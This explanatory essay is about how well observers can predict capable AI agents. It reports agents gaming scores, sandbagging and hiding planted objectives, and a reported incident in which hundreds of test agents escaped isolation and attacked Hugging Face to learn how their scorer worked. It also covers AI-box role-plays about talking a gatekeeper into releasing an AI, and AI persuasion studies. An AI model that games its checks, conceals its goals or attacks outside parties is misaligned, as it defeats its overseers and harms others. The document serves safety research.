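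Some prompts described the same decision in different ways. For example, in one the model was to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, and a third offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. An agent that maximizes its expected score should say yes above a 20% chance in all three. The strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined in detail came close to doing so. Weaker models often said yes only at a higher chance when the prompt described a bet. For the best models, a formula fitted to two descriptions in two domains accurately predicted decisions under the third description in the third domain.

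This is compatible with the view that more capable agents are harder to predict, because Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from the model's own answers about the same case. It's as if the observer asked the driver how likely he thought a closure was and then predicted his route. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. The study is good evidence that capable models act consistently on their beliefs and on the payoffs in their instructions, but it doesn't show that anyone could have guessed those beliefs. If a model noticed something in a patient's record that a doctor had missed, the doctor would still have to ask the model what it believed in order to predict its decision.

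Even a copy of the model may not reveal what the original believes. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half the variation in those probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write. Two copies with the same weights and evidence can therefore reason differently and reach different decisions.

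The study covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, with the options spelled out. The models couldn't look for more information or plan over several steps, and they had no obvious reason to lie. An agent with such a reason could state a false probability. Making thirteen decisions consistent with the lie would be harder, especially if acting on a false belief led to worse outcomes for the agent, but a capable agent might accept those outcomes when it knew someone was testing it.

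### What the observer gains from the goal

Suppose a mining company wants to make as much money as possible and approaches a farmer about buying his field. If the farmer knows this goal, he can predict the direction of the outcome, because the company will try to end up richer. He can rule out an offer that the company knows is more than the field is worth to it. He can also expect some intermediate steps, such as surveying the ground and arranging finance. If the company finds a rich seam of ore under the field, he can expect it to keep quiet, because telling him would raise the price.

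He still can't tell whether the company will buy his field, lease it, or buy his neighbour's and tunnel across. He also doesn't know when it will act, since it might get a better price by waiting for a bad harvest. Its response to the survey is particularly hard to predict because he hasn't seen the results.

An observer can safely rule out an action only if some alternative is better whatever the agent might know. For example, a country lane that always takes 60 minutes is worse than a back road that always takes 50, so the driver will never choose the lane. But if the back road sometimes floods, he may know that it has flooded today and that the highway is closed. The lane is then his best route. If the observer has left out a condition like this, a better-informed agent can surprise her without acting against its goal.

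An agent may also choose its actions to mislead observers. The driver's turn was informative because he had no reason to hide what he knew. If rivals treat every offer from the mining company as a sign of ore, the company has a reason to bid for some fields without ore too. The farmer then learns less from an offer, even though he knows exactly what the company wants.

### Steps that many goals favour

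An observer doesn't need to know an agent's plan to predict its intermediate steps. Sometimes she can calculate whether the agent will take a particular step. At a 10% chance of closure, reading the traffic report cuts the driver's average trip from 36 minutes to 32, so he should read it if that takes less than four minutes. At 40%, it cuts the average from 50 minutes to 38, so he should read it if that takes less than twelve. She can predict this without knowing what the report says. But once he has read it, he knows something she doesn't, which makes his next action harder to predict.

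Instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps help with many different goals, extends this reasoning beyond a single goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists surviving, acquiring resources and information, and protecting one's present goal among the proposed steps. An agent can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed, and the same is true of nearly any other errand.

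Tarsney tries to make the claim precise for agents whose goals we don't know. He imagines drawing an agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome or excluding any goal in advance, and assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

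If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival often fits this pattern because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

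Most real choices are harder to rank because they give up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts a random agent's choice. An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates his construction. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it can rule that disaster out. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%. Someone who knew the agent's goal could easily predict its choice, but instrumental convergence alone isn't enough to predict it.

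Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting agents that could gain nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would help with almost any goal, and an agent might take large risks to gain that ability. The claim predicts much less about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can come close to such power and pursuing it has serious drawbacks. Gaining power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. In one of his examples, friends ordering a pizza defer to each other so readily that any one of them could dictate the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without depriving the others of it. Conflict becomes likely when they want different things and won't defer.

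### Objections to predicting power-seeking

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to show that many AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them.

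He also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, roughly, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent can reach 99 final outcomes if it stays on and one if it shuts down. If every ranking of the 100 outcomes is equally likely, there is a 99% chance that its favourite is one of the 99, so it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep forever. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, the same count gives about a 91% chance that the agent's favourite outcome is there. This suggests that counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do, since a sensible agent would probably see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. The alternative, that engineers can make most agents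 safe by offering them Dreamland, is much less plausible.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who wants to help an old woman across the street isn't at risk of robbing her just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He argues that training could likewise make some values much more probable than others. Turner's theorem doesn't model training, so we can't use it to estimate those probabilities.

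This objection is especially strong when the goal is known, because the observer can then check whether power helps with that particular goal and what the agent would have to give up to get it. Buying a fleet of cars wouldn't get the driver into town sooner. But an agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can almost always use another computer, so the observer can confidently predict that it will take a free one. She can't predict that it will steal one unless she knows how much weight, if any, it gives to other people's property.

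A partial description of the goal can therefore seriously mislead an observer. Thorstad discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that wants to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. He replies that language models already understand why people wouldn't want this. But an agent can understand what people want without wanting it too. Russell's prediction is reasonable if the agent cares only about finding a cure quickly, though few observers would have thought of that method in advance, and it fails if the agent also cares about the people it experiments on. An observer who knows only that the agent wants to cure cancer doesn't yet know enough about its goal to use the choice formula.

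### Testing how far goals constrain behaviour

Experiments could measure how much knowing an agent's goal helps people predict what it will do in new settings. One group of forecasters would know only the goal, a second would see only the agent's past behaviour, and a third would have both. All would record their predictions before the agent acted. The tasks should take many steps and let the agent discover things the forecasters don't know. If the third group did no better than the second, knowing the goal would add little to seeing past behaviour.

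The forecasters should predict actions and results separately, and the experimenters should repeat the tasks with more capable agents. If intelligence makes actions harder to predict but results easier, forecasts of actions should become less accurate as the agents become more capable, while forecasts of results should become more accurate. Another group of forecasters could see the agent's stated beliefs, which would extend Smolin and Wilder's work beyond single decisions. The experimenters could then give the agent a reason to lie, to test how much of that group's advantage depends on the agent's honesty.

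Instrumental convergence needs a different test. Experimenters could give agents goals for which extra resources are useful, useless or costly, and measure how much of its goal each agent sacrifices to get them. If agents gathered resources even when this worked against their goals, instrumental reasoning couldn't explain it, and a habit from training would be a more likely cause. If they gathered resources only when it helped, an observer would predict them better by working out what each agent's goal requires than by relying on what most goals favour.

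These tests require agents whose goals the experimenters already know. Chess programs nearly meet this requirement, which is one reason they are useful examples. With a language model, experimenters can write a goal into the prompt, but they must also show that the model is pursuing it.

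## Whether an AI system's goal can be known

Suppose the observer no longer knows what the driver wants, and sees him take the 30-minute highway into town instead of the 50-minute back road. Three explanations fit what she saw equally well. He may want to get there quickly, which is what she will probably conclude. He may want to arrive as late as possible but be so bad at choosing roads that he always picks the wrong one. Or he may not care when he arrives and take the highway out of habit.

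Watching the driver for longer doesn't reveal his goal. Suppose the highway closes, and he takes the back road instead of the 90-minute diversion. He could be in a hurry and have chosen well again, want to be late and have made the same kind of mistake again, or be following a habit that is a little more complicated than it first looked.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The pair fits an observed policy π if

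p(R) = π

For any reward function whatsoever, there is a planner that makes the pair fit, namely the one that produces π regardless of R. This is the driver with the habit. To get the driver who wants to be late, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

An agent that can be described as competently pursuing a goal can also be described as pursuing the opposite goal and getting everything wrong.

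### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but this preference gives little reason to reject the driver who is always wrong about roads, even though he seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the driver who is always wrong is hardly more complicated than the driver in a hurry, because his program needs only two extra minus signs.

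The explanation that the driver acts out of habit is even simpler. It pairs the policy itself with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so it is barely more complex than the policy. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy, because we can compute the policy from the pair.

The explanation that most people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's mistakes as well as their goal. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of a shopper's offer for a box of chocolates would have to separate the effect of the digits from how much she wanted the chocolate. Her behaviour isn't enough to do this, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and can change when someone argues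 with them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation contains extra information. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. Developers have further evidence about an AI system because they know how they trained it. For example, a chess program's moves are consistent with the absurd suggestion that it wants to lose and wins every game by mistake, but we can rule this out because we know it was trained to win.

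Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so she can predict every action despite the ambiguity. The ambiguity matters when the agent's competence changes. Suppose the driver gets a navigation system that reliably finds the best route for whatever he wants. If he is in a hurry, he will still take the highway when it is open, but if he wants to be late, he will switch to a slower road. Similarly, someone who wants to predict a more capable version of an AI system may need to know which explanation of the current version is right.

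A model that fails a difficult programming test may lack the skill, or it may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Both explanations fit the low score, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will perform when it has a reason to succeed.

### The charge of circularity

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that forecasting an AI system's safety from its goal begs the question. They consider three accounts of what a utility function is.

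One account treats a utility function as a summary of what a system does, so a rabbit desires carrots in the sense that it tends to eat them. To know that a system doesn't want to hurt people, we would then already have to know that it tends not to hurt them. Predicting behaviour from the goal is circular if the summary has to include the behaviour we are trying to predict. An observer can avoid the circularity by summarizing only past behaviour and expecting it to continue, though that expectation may mislead her in a new setting.

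On another account, a utility function is something the system learns in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its makers assume it wants to solve labyrinths, but it has learned to like red floors, so when it gets red paint in the outside world, it starts painting the ground. They argue that finding out what the robot learned seems to require already being able to predict what it will do.

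Learning an AI system's goal requires some prediction, but not necessarily the prediction we want to make. A robot's makers could leave it in a locked room with a pot of red paint and see what it does. The result would be evidence about how it will behave outside, just as a crash test is evidence about how a car will behave on the road. The harder problem is that the makers would have to think of testing it with paint. They might also look for evidence in the robot's software.

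On the last account, engineers write the utility function directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing this function would solve the prediction problem, but they call it a technological fantasy for the systems most likely to reach general intelligence. They are right about today's language models, which learn whatever goals they have. Chess programs fit the account better because programmers write the rules for winning into them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede more than they need to, since an observer who knows the agent's goal may still lack the information needed to predict what it will do.

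Their criticism is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it does apply to anyone who predicts that an AI system will be safe because its goal is safe, without independent evidence of what that goal is. The most tempting substitute for such evidence is the training objective, the score that developers train a system to raise.

### The score and the goal

A training objective can mislead an observer. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to race, but they rewarded it for points. Armstrong and Mindermann recount that it didn't finish the course, because it had found a way to get a high score by crashing round in circles. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means raising the score in a way the designers didn't intend. Someone who knew the scoring rule could have predicted a high score, but would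 probably have expected the boat to reach the finish line.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the score is sound. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on agents trained in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behavior in training but different behavior in a new setting.

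In the original levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour, so observers couldn't tell which goal the agent had. Moving the coin distinguished the two goals, but it didn't remove the deeper ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The agent could still have wanted the coin and been strangely bad at noticing it, though this is implausible because it handled the obstacles well.

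### A motive found afterwards

In July 2026, investigators faced a similar puzzle with much more capable agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

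The investigators concluded that most of the agents seemed to want to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. An obvious guess would be that they wanted to steal the answers, but they already had a way to produce those. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, though METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up that check.

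Someone who knew in advance that the agents wanted to pass, had the answers and would be scored only on those answers would have predicted that they would hand them in and stop. To foresee the attack, she would also have needed to know about the agents' false belief. Their goal was also more complicated than "each agent wants to pass its own task", because some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

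The investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Almost none of this evidence existed before the event. The motive they inferred would also have fitted many other actions, such as attacking a different company or giving up.

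People could have made a more general forecast. CoastRunners and many later cases had already given them reason to expect that agents set on a high score would look for another way to get it when the intended way was closed. That forecast would have justified closer supervision, even though no one could have predicted from it that hundreds of agents would cooperate or whom they would attack.

### Auditors and planted goals

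Investigators of a real incident can't check whether they have identified the right motive, so researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and then ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it.

Anthropic ran such a game with four human teams in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions another 2025 game, in which auditors couldn't identify sandbagging models with only black-box access, which let them give a model inputs and read its outputs but not look inside it.

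Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game, because they already know the answer. They also differ in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives these as limits of games with human auditors, and researchers have since turned to AI agents as auditors.

AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. The models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked, because the researchers trained them not to. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

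| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write a user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

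Looking inside a model sometimes helped, but no internal tool did as well as the best black-box tools. The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, its success rate ranged from 22.2% for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing, to 51.3% for models that had learned it from documents describing it.

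Auditors often had the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The reports described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat, but when the auditor had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

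An AI system's goal is easier to find if the auditor knows what to look for. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models and asked which of them were trying to sabotage Anthropic. An automated agent had already tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. Within two hours, the auditor correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

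The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. One mentioned its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning.

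These experiments provide little evidence about auditing a much more capable agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably more capable than the models it audited, most of which started from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Even with that advantage, it failed most of the time using chat alone. A better auditor might do much better. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. Many of the 14 behaviours are also habits, such as flattery, rather than goals that a model would make plans to achieve.

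### Forecasting without naming a goal

An observer may be able to predict an AI system's behaviour without knowing its goal. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, June 2026) introduces behaviour forecasters, which are trained to predict a model's behaviour from records of what it has done. The models being predicted were reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering.

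A forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. It reads one question along with the target's reasoning and answer, then predicts either how likely the target is to give the same answer if asked again, or how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. To make the training data, the researchers ran the target ten times on each question and, for the second prediction, ten more times on each shortened version.

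The forecasters were compared with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, much larger models that read the same reasoning but had no training on the target. The table gives the results for a small target, Qwen3.5-2B. A score of 1 means the predictions ranked the cases perfectly, and 0 means they were no better than random.

| Predictor | Same answer if asked again | Effect of removing part of the question |
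|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that the larger models did. For this kind of prediction, experience with a particular model helped more than general ability. One likely reason is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A reader who takes the reasoning at face value can be misled, while a forecaster can learn which patterns in it matter. Another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, did worse than both larger models when it read its own reasoning and predicted its own behavior. This fits the idea that self-prediction is difficult, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

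The forecaster was as large as its target and began with everything the target had learned, so the results don't show that a weak predictor can foresee a much stronger agent. It also needed many examples and could do badly on unfamiliar material. When Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster for OLMo on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, a set of logic puzzles, its score for repeated answers was 0.005. After a little training on the puzzles, the score rose to 0.438. A forecaster like this could be useful for a model that answers millions of similar questions. It is much less likely to anticipate something like the Hugging Face attack, because there were no earlier examples of 700 agents attacking a company together.

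### Published rules for behaviour

Developers can also make a model more predictable by publishing a description of how it should behave and training it to match. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. In character training, developers try to give a model stable traits, such as honesty, that carry over to situations no rule covers.

The case for this approach is that it works with people. If you know that an accountant is honest, you can predict that she won't hide a loss from you, even if you know nothing about accounting. Similarly, a user who has read that a model should give candid feedback can expect it to point out the flaws in his business plan. A published description also supplies some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, since the developers state in it which goals they intended and what would count as a mistake.

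AuditBench provides some evidence that descriptions can shape behaviour. The researchers trained half of the models on documents that merely described a behaviour, and the models then behaved that way. But developers would want to avoid these behaviours, and the models concealed them, so a published description can't assure a user that a model has learned nothing else. One of the harmless models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment had trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, yet it misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because it started from an internal version that also misbehaved more.

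Levy and colleagues note that researchers often judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict a system's behaviour. We could judge a published description of a model in the same way. Experimenters could take two models with different descriptions and ask people to predict how one of them will respond to requests where the descriptions imply different responses. Some people would see the right description, some the other model's, and some neither. If all three groups did equally well, the description would not be helping them, and they would be relying on what they expect of any polite chatbot.

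The requests should include some where the model would do worse by following the description, such as an impossible task that it could pass only by cheating. The experimenters should report the results for these separately, because a good overall average can hide wrong predictions on them. If people correctly predict 99.9% of a million responses, they still get a thousand wrong, and those could be odd turns of phrase or attacks on another company.

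## How AI systems fare against expert human persuaders

One way to out-argue a more capable agent is to persuade an audience to side against it. Researchers have recently measured how well skilled human persuaders do this against AI systems. Earlier evidence includes a few role-plays and a well-publicized debate on stage.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a highly capable AI would be safe in a sealed computer with a single text channel to its programmers, because the programmers could always refuse to let it out. He challenged them to a game in which he would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. He would pay them if they kept him in. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let him out.

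After the second game he wrote some suggested rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI also decides what is true in the imaginary world, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say the AI has provided one. Both sides keep the conversation secret.

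In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. These opponents seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers were a random sample, which they weren't. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why some gatekeepers gave in. The games are evidence against the claim that nobody who has firmly resolved to refuse can be persuaded by text. But the persuader was human, so the games can't show how much difference greater intelligence would make. The gatekeepers who gave in also had only money to lose, just $10 and $20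 for the first two. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, but would have to hold out for years rather than two hours.

### Project Debater

IBM began work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a human champion. According to *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), it searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the topic. It added stock arguments that suit many debates, such as the risk that a ban will create a black market. It also listed claims its opponent might make, listened for them in the opponent's speech and replied with prepared counter-arguments.

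In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidizing preschools against Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championship. Both had 15 minutes to prepare. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. At the start, 79% supported subsidies and 13% opposed them, so there were far more people Natarajan could win over than the machine could.

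Business Standard's *Man vs machine* reported that the audience voted Natarajan the winner. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) called the debate a draw because 17% of the opponents and 17% of the supporters had changed their minds. These figures are consistent with a win for Natarajan, since 17% of the supporters is about 13% of the audience and 17% of the opponents is about 2%, so he would have gained many more people than he lost. The two figures may also be a single 17-point swing to Natarajan, counted once from each side.

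The system lost the audience vote, although more than half the audience said it had enriched their knowledge and only about 20% said so of Natarajan. Slonim and colleagues also asked people to read the system's speeches on 78 topics. Its opening speeches scored close to those of human experts, but significantly lower, and in 2021 they concluded that humans still prevailed in debate.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that language models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness, and recommended re-examining the question as models improve.

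### The 2026 experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders every reasonable advantage. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data.

In the first three experiments, each listener discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The partner was either a human persuader or one of several leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and listeners were not told which. They rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against this group.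 The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

Some of the 295 human persuaders were ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Others had won a four-round persuasion tournament on the site. A third group had debated at world championships, and each of them held about five practice conversations with real listeners before the first experiment. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000.

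For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations aimed at persuading strangers over their careers. They earned £140 an hour during the study and received the issues a week ahead.

The AI models out-persuaded every group. In the second experiment, the AI kept its lead even after the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against it, review their results and see what it would have said at key moments in their conversations.

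An earlier version of the paper put that lead over the canvassers at 5.9 points on the 100-point scale. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, so the AI moved them by about 12.8, and the canvassers had a little over half the AI's effect. The gap in chess is much larger, since a champion can expect to score only a percent or two against the best programs. But the two measures aren't strictly comparable, because an audience that hears both sides may give the whole decision to whichever speaker is slightly more persuasive.

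### Raising real money

People can state a new opinion about the monarchy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether listeners would donate money. Each received a £1 bonus and could give any share of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

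According to the latest version of the paper, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio was slightly lower in the earlier version, where listeners gave an average of 17.2 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

This result is modest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donors gave up money, which is more than participants in most persuasion experiments have to do. However, they lost at most £1, and many people who donate to a children's charity are glad to have done it. A study with larger losses could still support the prediction.

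### How fair the contest was

Two rules of the experiments slowed the human persuaders down. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text, which also kept canvassers from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared themselves. The persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Both rules had sensible purposes, but an expert who could paste in prepared answers might have done better.

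The human persuaders also could not be seen or heard, and they had no history with the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they recruited, and that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to someone a person already trusts. For example, a doctor who texts her own patient has an existing relationship that the canvassers lacked.

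In the first two experiments, listeners dropped out less often when their partner was an AI. This could also have distorted the comparison if the people who quit were the hardest to persuade. The researchers recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the missing listeners, and the AI was still more persuasive.

AI systems' lead over well-prepared humans in text conversations therefore looks solid. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, labeled it "superpersuasion" and called the results definitive. They are close to definitive about which side is more persuasive in these conversations, but "superpersuasion" may suggest an ability to talk anyone into anything, and a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is very far from that.

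### Why the AI models won

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models won mainly by supplying more information. To test this, they made the models write messages about as long as the debaters', averaging 51 words, and wait about 92 seconds before replying.

The models didn't follow instructions about length very precisely, so the researchers corrected the target each day. Let E be the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already finished. The new target was

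(E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words in the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words. Meeting that target would bring its final average to 51.

Under these limits the AI lost its lead, and the coached debaters could tie with it. In the earlier version's figures, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven. They also found the slower AI more human.

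Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The limits cut words, speed and claims together, so any of these might have made the difference. A persuader who makes many claims may also be better organized or more confident. In the donation experiment, listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions didn't mention. This might mean that the AI has strengths beyond the number of facts it supplies, or only that listeners give high ratings on everything to a partner who has persuaded them.

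If the explanation is right, the AI's advantage in these experiments had little to do with finding arguments that no human could have found. A human debater who had more time and typed faster might have made many of the same points. In chess, by contrast, a strong program wins by choosing moves its opponent would not have considered.

### What raises or lowers a model's persuasiveness

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives stronger evidence about the causes because it deliberately varied them. The researchers had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly with another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

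The study varied the models' size and their post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a huge collection of text. In one method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least a dozen possible replies would be, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. In another, the model learned to imitate conversations that had been persuasive. The table shows how each change affected opinions, measured on a 100-point scale, and the share of claims rated accurate.

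| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 | Higher among models with the same post-training, mixed among commercial ones |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 points |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 points |
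| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably came from post-training. That difference was larger than the predicted gain from training with a hundred times more computing power. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness also raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

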